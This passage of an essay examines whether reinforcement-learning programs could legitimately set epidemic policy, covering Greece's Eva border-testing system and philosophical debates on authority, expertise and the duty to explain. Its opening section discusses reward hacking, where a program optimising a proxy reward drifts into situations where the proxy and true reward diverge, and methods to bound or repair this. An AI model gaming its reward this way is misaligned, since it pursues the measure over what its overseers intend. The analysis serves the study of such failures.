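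Checking the proxy against past experience may not reveal the problem. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) finds that in all five test environments it examines, including the pandemic one, the proxy and the true reward tend to rise and fall together under an ordinary policy. This correlation stops being a reliable guide when a program optimises the proxy, because optimisation leads the program into unusual situations, where the two rewards can diverge.

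Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, propose training a program to do well under the worst true reward that has a given correlation, r, with the proxy. Let P be the new policy's average proxy reward, measured in standard deviations above the average for an existing reference policy. Let χ² measure how far the new policy departs from the reference policy in its actions and the situations they lead to. The improvement in the true reward, also in standard deviations, is then at least

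$$rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - P^2}.$$

If r = 0.8, P = 1 and χ² = 2, the true reward must improve by at least 0.2. If the new policy achieves the same proxy reward by departing further from existing practice, so that χ² = 5, this lower bound falls to −0.4, and the new policy might be worse than the old one.

This makes precise the sensible caution that a government policy's success on a proxy is weaker evidence when the policy differs more from what the government has done before. The guarantee also requires that the correlation be right, although nobody can observe the true reward directly, and that the new policy never do anything the reference policy never does. A country's first national lockdown would fail the second condition.

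Another approach is to ask people which outcomes they prefer and use their answers to correct the reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests this on pandemic lockdowns, among other problems, by comparing complete runs of the simulation. But the answers come from a formula instead of people, and the formula uses the known true reward with some random error. This is a reasonable way to test the method, but it cannot show that real people's answers would reveal what the designers had overlooked.

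### What worked at the Greek border

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can improve public health measures outside a simulator comes from Greece. In the summer of 2020, the country wanted to admit tourists but could test only a fraction of them. From 6 August to 1 November, a system called Eva chose which travellers to test at all 40 points of entry. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe its design and results in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

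Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival. Eva sorted travellers into types, mainly by country, with separate types for regions that looked especially risky. Every day it used test results from about the last two weeks to estimate the share of each type that was infected. Only about two travellers in a thousand tested positive and few visitors came from some countries, so Eva used a statistical method that works with sparse data.

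Eva then allocated the available tests, using some on the types with the highest estimated infection rates and others on types whose rates were uncertain. Testing only the first group would have caught the most cases that day, but Greece would soon have known nothing about the other types. Researchers call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must decide which slot machines to try. The travellers Eva selected isolated for one or two days until their results arrived, and those who tested positive went into quarantine.

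Bastani and colleagues estimate that during the peak season Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have. In October, when there were fewer arrivals and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio was 1.36. They estimate that in the peak season Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infections as rules that targeted travellers by their home country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests. In October, it found 1.09 to 1.14 times as many as these rules.

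Greece did not test people at random for comparison, so Bastani and colleagues had to estimate what random testing would have found. They used inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to results from travellers who were less likely to be tested. The table illustrates the method with invented numbers.

| Traveller type | Arrivals | Tests by Eva | Infections found | Estimated infections among all arrivals | Expected finds if 20% are tested at random |
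|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 20 | 4 |
| B | 3,000 | 300 | 1 | 10 | 2 |
| Total | 4,000 | 800 | 11 | 30 | 6 |

Eva tests half of type A and finds 10 infections, so there are probably about 20 in the whole group. Random testing with the same 800 tests would reach a fifth of all travellers and find about 6 infections instead of Eva's 11. This method works without a model of how the virus spreads, but it assumes that the tests within each type are effectively random, and the result is uncertain when infections are rare. For the peak season, random testing would have found an estimated 54.1% as many infections as Eva, give or take 8.7 percentage points.

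The result is impressive, even though the designers evaluated their own system. It is much stronger evidence than a high score in a simulator, because Eva learned from real travellers and received the results of its decisions within two days. When Bastani and colleagues tried to identify high-risk countries without this data, using only published case, death and testing figures, their predictions were hardly better than chance.

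Eva's designers also accepted limits on its performance. After consulting lawyers, epidemiologists and policymakers, they followed the principle of data minimisation in European privacy law, which allows an organisation to collect only the data it needs. They left out travellers' occupations, for example, which might have improved the predictions but seemed too invasive. They chose an algorithm that gives each type of traveller a simple risk score, because officials would have found the alternatives harder to follow. This helped the designers explain why Eva used tests on travellers who did not seem especially risky. Eva was therefore not the system that would have caught the most infections, but its designers thought these limits helped to make it acceptable and useful.

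Lockdowns lack most of the features that made Eva successful. Eva made thousands of small decisions a day, and each test had a clear result. A government can impose only one national lockdown at a time, the effects take weeks to appear, and it cannot observe what would have happened otherwise. Asking a traveller to isolate for two days partly to gather information is a modest imposition, but exploration that meant confining a city to find out what happens would be very hard to defend. This is one reason researchers train lockdown policies in simulators.

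Eva's objective, the number of infected travellers found, was also narrow and easy to count. The government made a broader decision itself, using Eva's estimates to help identify countries whose travellers should have to show a negative test before arrival. This rule cut non-essential travel from those countries by about 39%. Bastani and colleagues write that one could in theory calculate an optimal threshold for imposing the rule, but they found it difficult to get decision-makers to state how they would trade infections against travel, and officials preferred to keep some flexibility to consider other factors.

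### Coercion on contested evidence

Governments cannot always wait for evidence as good as Eva's. In early 2020 they had to rely on models that experts disputed when deciding whether to confine people. Philosophers have asked whether such evidence can meet the demand for public justification, which requires reasons that every reasonable person could accept.

The usual answer is that a government may rely on a factual claim if scientists agree on it. Dahlquist and Kugelberg (2021), in *Public justification and expert disagreement over non-pharmaceutical interventions for the COVID-19 pandemic*, argue that this standard would have made most pandemic measures illegitimate. Scientists agreed that the virus caused a dangerous disease, but not on how well particular measures worked. Governments often introduced several at once, which made their effects hard to separate even later. Waiting for agreement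 would have done great harm. Dahlquist and Kugelberg cite an estimate from a modelling study that restrictions prevented about 3.1 million deaths in 11 European countries by early summer 2020.

They propose a weaker standard, the "negative consensus view". A government may rely on a factual claim to justify a measure if research with reasonable methods gives the claim some support, or at least makes it a reasonable hypothesis, and the relevant experts have no consensus that it is false. The reasons for the measure must also appeal to values that everyone can share, and the measure's burdens must be proportionate.

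Dahlquist and Kugelberg's main example is the disinfection of public places. In early 2020, laboratory studies had found coronaviruses on surfaces up to a week after researchers put large amounts there. New York is reported to have spent hundreds of millions of dollars that year on cleaning its subway. Later studies under more realistic conditions suggested that surfaces mattered little. On the usual standard, the cleaning was never legitimate, because experts had not agreed that it would help. Dahlquist and Kugelberg think it was legitimate at first but would stop being legitimate if experts came to agree that it was useless.

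Dahlquist and Kugelberg argue that making an exception for emergencies would not save the usual standard, because a government would still need some standard for the evidence it uses in an emergency, and because experts also disagree about drug laws and obesity, where there is plenty of time. Requiring agreement only on basic facts, such as that the virus is dangerous, would not rule out a useless measure.

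This seems right, and it means that uncertainty about a model does not by itself make a lockdown illegitimate. But it does much less to justify a lockdown as optimal, because almost any competently computed policy would pass the weaker test, and so would many rivals, including rules designed by hand. A new policy from a neural network might pass only because nobody has studied it enough to agree that it fails. Dahlquist and Kugelberg say their conditions set the limits of what is permissible but do not identify the ideal measure. They think the choice must be democratic when one option has better evidence and another fits shared values better.

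Italy and Sweden show how wide those limits can be. They responded to the first wave very differently, and *Lessons From Italy's and Sweden's Policies in Fighting COVID-19* describes both approaches as scientifically informed. It concludes that expert authority could not settle the political decision in such a case.

Reid (2024), in *Does public justification face an 'expert problem'?*, is less confident that public justification can deal with expert knowledge. He imagines a government defending a law by saying that "computer models show" it will improve environmental health. Most citizens have no way to check this claim and can only repeat it. If reasonable people must accept it anyway, public justification amounts to uncritical deference, but if they may reject whatever they cannot check, hardly any modern law can be publicly justified. A standard that lets governments use most factual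 claims avoids both results but rules out very little.

A common response is that people can judge the experts instead of the evidence, by their qualifications, their honesty and how far they agree. Reid doubts that this works well in a pandemic, when knowledge changes quickly, experts disagree and often have only partial knowledge, and it is hard to say who counts as an expert. Learned policies add another difficulty, because experts may agree that a training method is sound and a simulator is respectable without agreeing that a particular policy will work in a particular country.

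*When is Lockdown Justified?* (White, van Basshuysen and Frisch, 2021) defends the first lockdowns more directly, focusing on the United Kingdom. It responds to the philosopher Eric Winsberg and colleagues, who argue that freedom is the default and that greater restrictions need stronger justification. White and colleagues accept this in normal times, but they think a government may act on weaker evidence when people's ordinary behaviour puts others at unacceptable risk and there is no time to learn more.

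To explain which risks are unacceptable, they draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who holds that we may expose someone to a risk only as part of a fair system that benefits her too. Driving usually meets this condition, since most people endangered by other people's cars also gain from being able to travel. An unrestricted epidemic fails it, because an elderly woman who has to stay at home to avoid infection gains little from everyone else's freedom to go out, and still faces more danger whenever she buys food. Everyone is also at risk if hospitals become too full to treat them.

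White and colleagues admit that the models of March 2020 relied on many educated guesses, but argue that critics misunderstood what the models were for. A report from Imperial College London projected about two million deaths in the United States without restrictions or changes in behaviour. The report called this scenario unlikely, so the much lower actual death toll does not refute it. Governments could use such projections to draw rough conclusions, for example that milder measures would not stop hospitals from being overwhelmed. Those conclusions could be reliable even if the exact numbers were not.

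This is a good defence of acting on the rough conclusions of uncertain models, but it does not show that their precise recommendations are optimal. The conclusion that hospitals will overflow unless contacts fall sharply may hold across a wide range of assumptions, but a recommendation to cut contacts by 50% on 62 days and by 25% on 46 is less likely to. In Khatami and Gopalappa's study, a small change in the transmission rate changed the best policy.

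White and colleagues also limit their argument to the initial decision, and to affluent countries that could soften the effects of a lockdown. They compare the first lockdown to holding a suspect for 24 hours before bringing charges. Afterwards, the government must keep gathering evidence, look for less burdensome measures and lift restrictions that turn out to do more harm than good. Reinforcement learning could help find less burdensome measures. But by the time there is enough data to calibrate a simulator well, there will often be time for public deliberation too, and the emergency will no longer excuse acting without it.

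## Does knowing the best policy give a right to impose it?

Suppose the ministry has solved all of these problems. Its model is accurate, its reward function weights everything correctly, and restricting travel when infections are high really is the best policy, so any resident who disagrees is wrong. The ministry still may not have a right to enforce the restriction. Many political philosophers deny that knowledge alone gives anyone a right to rule, and even the leading defender of authority through better judgement has conceded that expertise is not enough by itself.

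### Obeying in order to do what one already should

That defender is the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who restated his theory in *The Problem of Authority*. He calls it the service conception, because an authority serves people by helping them do what they already have reason to do.

The central idea is the normal justification thesis, on which one person normally has authority over another if the other would do better, by the reasons that already apply to her, by following that person's orders than by deciding for herself. Hershovitz (2003), in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, illustrates this with a patient, Andy, who knows nothing about medicine and is more likely to take the right drug if he obeys his doctor, Eboo. Dave, a doctor himself, has no such reason to obey his mother, who likes folk remedies. But Eboo might have authority even over Dave, who knows slightly more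 than Eboo, if Dave's feelings about his own illness cloud his judgement.

The reasons that count include unselfish ones. A resident has a reason not to infect her neighbours whether or not she cares about them, so a travel ban can serve her in Raz's sense even if she loses a holiday and only other people benefit. This helps anyone arguing from optimality, who has to explain why a region should accept a loss for the sake of others.

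An order from an authority also replaces the resident's own assessment of the case instead of being one more consideration to weigh. Raz calls this pre-emption. Suppose that over 100 weeks the resident would judge correctly 60 times whether to travel, that the ministry's rule would be right 90 times, and that their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree in about 42 weeks, and the rule will be right in 36 of those. If she always obeys, she does the right thing 90 times. If she follows her own view in half of the weeks when they disagree, she does the right thing only 75 times. She may keep thinking about whether the rule is right, but she does best if she doesn't act on her conclusions. (Raz allows that an order may not bind if it is clearly mistaken.)

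The anarchist philosopher Robert Wolff claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism* (Gur, 2024) re-examines the dispute between Wolff and Joseph Raz. Raz replies that a person who obeys for the right reasons still relies on her own judgement, because she has judged the authority more reliable than herself. He compares this to taking advice or using a technical device. A driver who lets a navigation app choose her route is still thinking for herself, and a resident who trusts a computed travel rule could say the same.

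### One rule for everyone

The service conception is most convincing when people need a common rule. Everyone needs to drive on the same side of the road, but it hardly matters which side. As Hershovitz explains, a body that can enforce a choice of side may have authority over drivers even if it has no expertise.

A travel restriction can work in the same way. Suppose a town has 1,000 commuters, and the trains are safe as long as no more than 500 of them travel on the same day. If each commuter tosses a coin every morning to decide whether to travel, the trains will be too full on nearly half the days. If the ministry assigns some days to odd-numbered houses and the rest to even-numbered houses, with 500 commuters in each group, the trains will always be safe. Everyone gains from the rule, and on Raz's account everyone has a duty to follow it.

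But this duty does not come from the rule's being optimal, since swapping the odd and even days would have worked just as well. If a university computes a better timetable than the ministry's, commuters who switch to it while everyone else follows the official one will only overcrowd the trains. In cases like this, the best rule has no authority until someone who can get people to follow it adopts it.

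Many epidemic measures are not pure coordination problems, which Raz defines as situations where nearly everyone has sufficient reason to prefer doing what nearly everyone else is likely to do. Someone who travels while everyone else stays at home gets an empty train and runs little risk. Her reason to obey must then be that she owes it to other people not to endanger them or take advantage of their restraint. Raz's account allows for such reasons, but the ministry can then tell her only that she ought to comply, not that she will be better off if she does.

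Even when residents have a duty to obey, the ministry needs a separate argument for using force. The service conception does not provide one, but in an epidemic the danger to others often will.

### What a resident should decide, and what she can know

Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies two further conditions in Raz's theory. One, the independence condition, requires that getting the matter right be more important than deciding it for oneself. Raz thinks a government should not choose people's careers or friends, even if it would choose better than they do, because people partly create their own lives through such choices.

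A short ban on crowded trains seems to meet the independence condition, since other people's lives depend on it. A ban that stops a healthy man of eighty from visiting his dying wife is harder to justify when he, his wife and her nurses all accept the risk. Adding a penalty for separating couples to the reward function would solve only part of the problem. It would account for how bad separation is for the couple, but the independence condition also concerns who should decide whether the visit is worth the danger.

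The other condition is that an authority must base its orders on its own attempt to weigh the reasons that apply to the people concerned. Getting good results by luck is not enough. In *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise*, the philosopher Fabienne Peter (2019) imagines a flight attendant who panics in an emergency and shouts random instructions that happen to get everyone out. She thinks he lacks legitimate authority because he does not know what he is doing. A ministry that happened to choose the best of several policies, without good grounds for trusting it, would lack legitimate authority for the same reason.

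Kirby also asks whether the people under an authority must be able to know it judges better than they do, and finds that Raz gives two incompatible answers. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz says they must be able to know this, since otherwise they could obey the right authority only by accident. Elsewhere he says a government with sound principles keeps its authority over citizens who wrongly reject those principles. He adds that Nazis and religious extremists are part of the reason for having governments.

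If residents must be able to know that a computed policy is more reliable than they are for the ministry to have authority over them, the ministry needs more than the best policy, perhaps an explanation or a long public record of correct forecasts. If residents need not be able to know this, the ministry can have authority over everyone at once, but it can no longer tell objectors that they are relying on their own judgement when they obey.

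*Authority and Expertise* makes a related argument that does not depend on any special requirement that people accept the experts. It holds that an expert's authority is plausible only as a way to make up for other people's unreliability, so obeying the expert must not expose people to much the same problem again. Suppose three organisations publish rival travel rules, one of which is right in 90 weeks out of 100 and the other two in 50 each. A resident who cannot tell them apart and picks one at random will be right in about 63 weeks, hardly better than the 60 she would manage alone. A government can solve this problem by choosing one official rule only if it is better than she is at recognising a good one.

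### Judging power by its results

Some theorists, usually called instrumentalists, judge power entirely by what it achieves. They hold that a government is legitimate if no feasible alternative would serve the right ends better. The philosopher Richard Arneson, the best-known defender of this view, argues that nobody has a basic right to a share in political power, because a vote is a form of power over other people's lives, and such power must be justified by its consequences. He thinks that if democracy is the best system, that is because it protects people's rights and interests better than the alternatives.

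Instrumentalism is the theory most favourable to computed policies. It is attractive when lives are at stake, because it can seem strange to let more people die so that others can feel they had a say. But an instrumentalist has to compare whole systems of government, not just single decisions. A ministry with the power to impose whatever policy its program computes will keep that power when the program is wrong, or when a new minister has rewritten the reward function to favour her own voters. An instrumentalist could therefore accept that this year's travel ban is the best one and still oppose a system that lets the ministry impose it.

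*A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence* (Sætra, 2020) examines the political harms that might follow if AI formed government policy. Sætra concludes that if AI became capable of this, such a technocracy might in theory improve participation and legitimacy as well as efficiency. A University of Oslo page on his work adds that the argument requires certain conditions to do with control and with setting society's direction. The page presents the argument partly as a challenge to democrats, who may need new and stronger arguments for human involvement in politics if that involvement is important.

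If people decide where society is heading and can keep the system under control, the AI acts more like a civil service than a ruler, and any right it has to direct them does not come from its knowledge alone. Sætra's later remarks are also more critical of technocratic thinking. On the podcast Pondering AI, he criticised the hope that engineers can "just optimize away" the social and political side of problems.

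### Being right and being boss

In *Democratic Authority*, David Estlund (2007) accepts that some political decisions are better than others, that some people know more about which are better, and that these people might be more accurate than any democracy. He denies that their knowledge gives them a right to rule, and calls the inference the expert/boss fallacy: "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even a doctor is allowed to treat a patient mainly because the patient has consented, not because the doctor knows best.

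Estlund requires political power to have a justification acceptable to all "qualified" points of view. He does not require everyone's consent, since hardly anyone has given it. The views of crazy or vicious people do not qualify, and neither does a belief that one's own race should rule the others. But a view can be false and still qualify, as with Rawls's public reasons.

A resident might accept every forecast the ministry makes but think that a year of seeing her grandchildren deserves more weight than the reward function gives it. If the ministry's values are sound, she is mistaken. But she is neither crazy nor vicious, so her objection could defeat a justification that relies on the ministry's superior moral knowledge. The ministry's claim to factual expertise is harder to reject. If its forecasts had publicly beaten everyone else's for ten years, it is hard to see how anyone with a qualified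 point of view could deny that they were better than a guess.

Critics complain that Estlund's requirement assumes too much. In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (Cato Unbound, 2006), the economist Bryan Caplan says "because I know best", at least if true, is a much better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He thinks the appeal to general acceptability comes very close to a circular defence of democracy. Estlund's *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson* (2011) responds to two philosophers with similar worries. David Copp describes a key feature of the requirement as a stipulation, and Gerald Gaus calls the argument for it "very modest".

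These critics have a point, because somebody has to decide which views are qualified, and a convinced technocrat might reject democracy on grounds no less reasonable than the resident's. If the technocrat's view is qualified, democracy fails the test as well. If it is not, Estlund needs to explain why doubting the experts is reasonable and doubting the voters is not. His best reply is that instrumentalists also need a principle about whose objections count. Their principle, that only correct objections count, is as much a moral claim as his.

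Estlund thinks that results matter. If only fairness mattered, he argues, a government could toss a coin between two proposals, since everyone would have the same zero chance of changing the outcome. He compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer must not release a prisoner just because he thinks the verdict was wrong, but the verdict would not bind him if juries were no better than chance at finding the truth. On this view, a decision procedure has to be fairly reliable, though not the most reliable there is, and its reliability has to be recognisable from all qualified points of view.

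To explain why anyone has a duty to obey, Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that if it would be wrong for a person to refuse consent to an authority, she is bound as if she had consented. He calls this normative consent. Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, describes it as "a very atypical kind of consent" and observes that it is not obvious how democracy relates to either authority or legitimacy.

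Normative consent may also favour rule by a program over democracy. *Normative Consent and Epistemic Conceptions of Democratic Authority* objects that if people must accept a procedure because it solves moral problems, they must accept the procedure that solves them best, and that might be rule by experts. If it is wrong to reject a parliament that manages epidemics tolerably well, it seems at least as wrong to reject a program that manages them superbly. Estlund can answer that some people could reasonably reject rule by a program, but then only the acceptability requirement rules the program out. He also applies normative consent only to authority, not to coercion. Even if residents had a duty to accept the program's orders, this argument would not permit the police to enforce them.

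### Advice, orders and accountability

In a dispute with Raz that Peter examines, the philosopher Stephen Darwall argues that expertise entitles a person only to advise. A financial expert may know how you should save for retirement, and you may do best by treating her recommendations as orders. But if you ignore them, you have not disobeyed her, because she has no standing to hold you to account. For Darwall, authority requires a relationship in which people can make claims on one another that each could reasonably accept. An elected government can have this standing because its power comes from a process in which citizens are accountable to each other.

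In reply, Raz concedes that an order does not meet the normal justification thesis when the only thing in its favour is that an expert thinks it right. Expertise has to be "mixed with other considerations", such as a need for people to coordinate. This is a major problem for anyone who hopes that a policy's optimality is enough to justify imposing it.

Peter tries to identify what else is needed, using an idea from Enoch. A pedestrian who steps onto a crossing gives drivers a reason to stop by activating their general reason to stop for anyone who crosses. An order can also give people a reason to act if it activates a reason they already have. The ministry's announcement of the timetable turns commuters' general reason to avoid overcrowding into a reason to travel on particular days. The retirement expert's instructions activate no such reason, because nobody has a general reason to do whatever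 experts recommend.

So Peter rejects Darwall's view that expertise can never support authority. She thinks it can when the expertise is available and the order activates a reason of this kind, and that a government can lose legitimacy by ignoring it. A ministry would be open to this criticism if it imposed a harsh lockdown despite having a reliable calculation that a milder one would work. But she argues that expertise tends to reach its limits quickly in politics, because many decisions involve facts and values that people can validly dispute. Authority must then come from people's accountability to one another under some procedure they can accept.

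It therefore matters that the ministry's policy is only assumed to be best. In practice, nobody can look up the correct weights, and people who disagree about them would still need a way to decide. Peter says this need does not by itself prove that the decision procedure must be democratic.

Hershovitz goes further and argues that the way a government decides can matter more than whether it decides correctly. Patients don't mind whether an expert doctor learned by reading or by practising, but citizens do mind if a government makes good decisions behind closed doors, because this denies them a part in shaping their own lives and treats them as less than equals. He concludes that a government could pass Raz's test and still be illegitimate.

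A supporter of Raz might answer that people have reasons to follow fair procedures, so the test already includes those reasons. Hershovitz replies that this would make the test empty, because it would then agree with whichever theory of legitimacy turned out to be true. For an order about prescription drugs, the test is supposed to show whether obeying leads to better decisions about drugs, not whether the decision was made in the right way. Rondel (2012) likewise argues in *Raz on Authority and Democracy* that the soundness of democratic decisions cannot fully explain their authority.

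### Competence without entitlement

Stone and Mittelstadt find the same mistake in research on automated decisions. Some researchers treat accuracy, efficiency, fairness or expertise as making a system legitimate, or their absence as making it illegitimate. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that these qualities bear on Lazar's "how" and "what" questions but do not answer the "who" question. In their example, you would manage a friend's money better than she does, but that does not settle whether you may manage it.

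The example is convincing, but it does not match an epidemic closely. Your friend's savings are her own business, so Raz could use the independence condition to explain why you may not take them over. A joint account is a better comparison. Even if you are a much better investor than your friend, you may not take control of money you own together. If the bank is about to collapse tonight and you cannot reach her, you may move the money somewhere safe. But once she answers the phone, being the better investor does not entitle you to keep deciding alone. If this is right, competence can justify urgent action in a shared matter without creating a standing right to rule.

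Stone and Mittelstadt also point out that automation can give people power they did not have before. When American courts began to use the risk-assessment software COMPAS in pretrial detention decisions, its maker, Northpointe, gained influence over who went to jail. Governments that buy lockdown software would give its designers similar influence over who may travel. The designers' knowledge of machine learning might be a good reason to hire them, but hiring them does not make their new power legitimate.

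Stone and Mittelstadt, like Lazar, think that a good enough end can excuse the use of illegitimate power, but that the people subject to it still have a moral complaint. If an unauthorised ministry closed the stations for a week to save thousands of lives, residents could object to its power even if they were glad it had acted. Instrumentalists, by contrast, think that nobody has been wronged if every alternative would have been worse, and that any remaining unease reflects a useful general suspicion of rulers who say they know best.

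### Facts and equal standing

Part of this dispute is about facts. An instrumentalist will support computed rule only if the program decides better than voters and officials over many years and the people who control it do not abuse it. Evidence bears on both conditions, and also on Hershovitz's suggestion that people who have no voice in politics become resigned and alienated. That effect would count against computed rule even for someone who cared only about results.

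Recent work on AI in government is often about risks of this kind. In *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance*, Machen (2025) warns of unpopular side effects and of a reversal of recent gains in diversity and participation. Machen recommends building AI for specific domains, placing it within debates among experts and the public, and making more room for deliberation and for knowledge that can't be quantified. An instrumentalist could accept all of this as a way to get better decisions. But Machen also calls environmental decisions political and contested, and if that is right, people would still have something to decide even with a perfect forecast.

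Suppose two countries impose the same travel ban with the same results, and their people are equally content. In one, an elected parliament adopts the ban. In the other, a ministry that nobody can remove imposes it because a program has correctly identified it as the best policy. An instrumentalist who cares only about such results has no reason to think that residents of the second country have a complaint that residents of the first lack. Hershovitz would say that they do, because their government has not treated them as equals. This disagreement is about values, so more evidence about epidemics or algorithms would not settle it.

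Estlund would also object to the second country, but his reason would be that the ministry's claim to know best could be rejected from some qualified points of view. This is a moral disagreement too, but it concerns what counts as a justification more than the value of having an equal say.

Those who value equal standing must decide how much worse an outcome they would accept to preserve it. If parliament's measure led to 1,010 deaths and the program's to 1,000, Hershovitz could say that deciding together was worth the difference, although the families of the extra ten might disagree. He probably would not say this if parliament's measure led to 100,000 deaths. He accepts that democracy may sometimes lead to too much harm to be worth keeping to, and that taking part in a fair procedure could lose its value if the results were consistently disastrous. A good enough computed policy might therefore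 override the claims of equal standing in a severe emergency.

In less extreme cases, a government can appeal to equal standing to justify a restriction to people who think it is mistaken. Viehoff (2014) argues in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority* that when a law comes from procedures in which everyone had an equal say, disobeying it fails to respect other people as equals. This reason can apply even to a resident who is right that the law is mistaken. A ministry that relies only on its superior knowledge cannot justify the law to her if she turns out to know better.

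## Can an explanation supply the missing justification?

A ministry that cannot justify a restriction by its superior knowledge might try explaining it instead. Hu and colleagues think that governments lose legitimacy when they cannot show people why a lockdown is necessary, and that computation can provide the explanation. But a resident who asks why the ministry closed the stations may want to know how it reached the decision or whether the decision was right.

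An official could tell a resident that hospital admissions rose over the weekend, that the program therefore recommended a closure, and that the minister signed the order on Monday. All of this could be true even if the decision was terrible. An economist who had never heard of the program could show that the closure did more good than harm, but the resident would still not know whether the ministry had reached its decision properly or had been lucky.

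Lazar calls a demonstration like the economist's a "mere justification", because it shows that an act was permissible but not how or why it happened. He says an explanation gives an audience the information it needs to reach a justified understanding. That information depends on what the audience wants to do. Someone who wants to copy a Lego castle needs the building steps. A citizen who wants to know whether her government is staying within its powers needs to know what rules it followed and who gave it the right to act.

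### From accountable power to a duty to explain

Lazar's case for a duty to explain starts from the claim that all power over other people is suspect. Those who hold it may wrongly interfere with people, they stand above the people they govern, and they can exclude everyone else from decisions about their shared life. Answering these objections requires limits on the power, ways to hold its users to account, and authorisation by the people.

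Lazar's next step is the publicity requirement, which says that the people who authorise a power must be able to tell whether its holders have the right to use it and are using it properly. They cannot hold a minister to the rules if they cannot tell when she breaks them. Lazar also thinks that equality depends partly on how people understand their relations with one another, so that people who cannot tell whether their government treats them as equals do not enjoy equality with it. Authorisation also resembles consent. Uninformed consent is of doubtful value, and people can hardly withdraw consent if they don't know whether it is still in force.

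To show that authorisation has to be public, Lazar imagines a town that appoints 100 special constables to deal with litter. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day, one of them orders you to pick up some litter that you did not drop. You cannot tell a constable from a busybody, so Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority over you.

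Those who govern must therefore be able to explain how they make decisions and who makes them. The explanation has to be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen, and officials must be able to give it on request. They need not attach an explanation to every decision, and can often explain the decision system as a whole.

This requirement is easier for users of neural networks to meet than it sounds, because citizens do not have to follow the arithmetic. Lazar wants them to know which rules and data the system uses, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether small changes in the data would have reversed the result. They should also know who made the important choices and be able to trace those people's authority back to the public. A health ministry could set out most of this in a few pages. The hardest part would be showing that the system responds to the right features of the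 situation rather than to an accident of its training.

Independent inspection can shorten the explanation citizens need to check on power, but it can't replace it. If inspectors had full access to the ministry's program and a good record of exposing abuses, residents could reasonably rely on their report. But residents would still need to know who appointed the inspectors, what they looked at, and what happens when they find something wrong.

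Lazar has another argument, which is harder for inspectors to answer. Someone who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well determines her own life less than someone who makes the same choices and understands why they are right. Lazar thinks a community that relies on models nobody understands is in a similar position. The comparison is a little unfair to a program with a long record of good forecasts, since Raz would say that people use their own judgement when they follow a reliable guide for good reasons. But Lazar claims only that such a community is less self-determining than it could be, which is hard to deny.

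Even if every step of the argument succeeds, it shows only that explanation is necessary for legitimate power, not that it is sufficient. In Lazar's example, governments have left much of the enforcement of online copyright to large platforms, which avoid liability by promptly removing pirated material and therefore remove too much. A perfect explanation of the platforms' software would reveal that the companies had in effect rewritten copyright law without the authority to do so, but it would not give them that authority.

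### What the person under restriction can demand

Lazar thinks that governments owe explanations mainly to the political community. Kate Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022) defends a right that belongs to each individual. Its examples include IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify ineffective teachers. The model was complex and its details were proprietary, and teachers who lost their jobs could not find anyone to tell them why. Sarah Bax, a mathematics teacher, asked how the city could justify judging people by a measure it could not explain.

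Vredenburgh grounds the right to explanation in what she calls informed self-advocacy, a person's ability to tell decision-makers about her interests, plan her life around the rules, and challenge mistakes or unfairness. This ability matters most in institutions that give some people power over others and that nobody can avoid. Vredenburgh holds that a right must protect an important interest against a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only burdens that nobody could reasonably reject. She argues that a right to explanation meets all three conditions.

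She distinguishes three kinds of explanation. An intentional explanation gives the motives behind an action, a causal explanation gives the causes of what happened, and a normative explanation gives the reasons that actually count in favour of it. Her proposed right covers causal and normative explanations of rules, including causal explanations that concern a whole population, and she wants experts to help people with them free of charge. The right does not depend on access to anyone's motives, which suits computed policies because it is far from clear that a neural network has motives.

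The two theories can disagree about who has a complaint. If a ministry closes the stations for good reasons but without authority, Lazar thinks the traveller whom the police turn away may have no complaint of her own, while the public does. In the footnotes Lazar describes Vredenburgh's argument as complementary, and for lockdowns the two duties largely overlap. A resident who asks why she was fined can be told that she travelled in a restricted week, and anything else she might want to know is about a rule that covers everyone.

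The individual right still adds something, because people have to plan around the rule. A hotel owner deciding whether to hire staff for the summer needs to know how many hospital patients would trigger a closure. A neural network that weighs eight facts about a district every Monday may produce better results than a fixed threshold, but it is much harder for her to plan around. On Vredenburgh's account, this disadvantages the hotel owner even if every closure is right.

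### Power that nobody can check

Brinkmann argues in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy* that a government can be legitimate even if the people it governs cannot know that it is. He takes legitimacy to be the right to rule, which includes at least a permission to coerce. His opening example is a conscript called Anthony, who looks hard for evidence that his country's war is just and finds none. The war is just, but for reasons known only to a few politicians and diplomats. Brinkmann agrees that forcing Anthony to fight is morally troubling, but denies that this shows legitimacy must be knowable.

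His main argument is that extremely unjust power is illegitimate, and since ordinary people sometimes cannot recognise extreme injustice, they sometimes cannot recognise illegitimacy either. He describes a talented working-class student of colour whose tutors at an elite college treat him more harshly than his classmates. The student drops out, and everyone, perhaps including the student himself, concludes that he lacked the ability. On a larger scale, many past societies depended on slavery or colonial exploitation, and some of their members were not in a position to see that this was wrong.

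Brinkmann adds that people use the idea of legitimacy to criticise entrenched power. If a government were illegitimate only when its subjects could see that it was, it could escape this criticism by controlling what they saw.

These arguments are weaker objections to Lazar than they seem. They show that power can be illegitimate without anyone being able to tell. Lazar can accept this, because the publicity requirement is that power cannot be *legitimate* unless people can tell that it is. If a ministry's reward function contained an extreme injustice that no resident could detect, both philosophers could call the resulting policy illegitimate.

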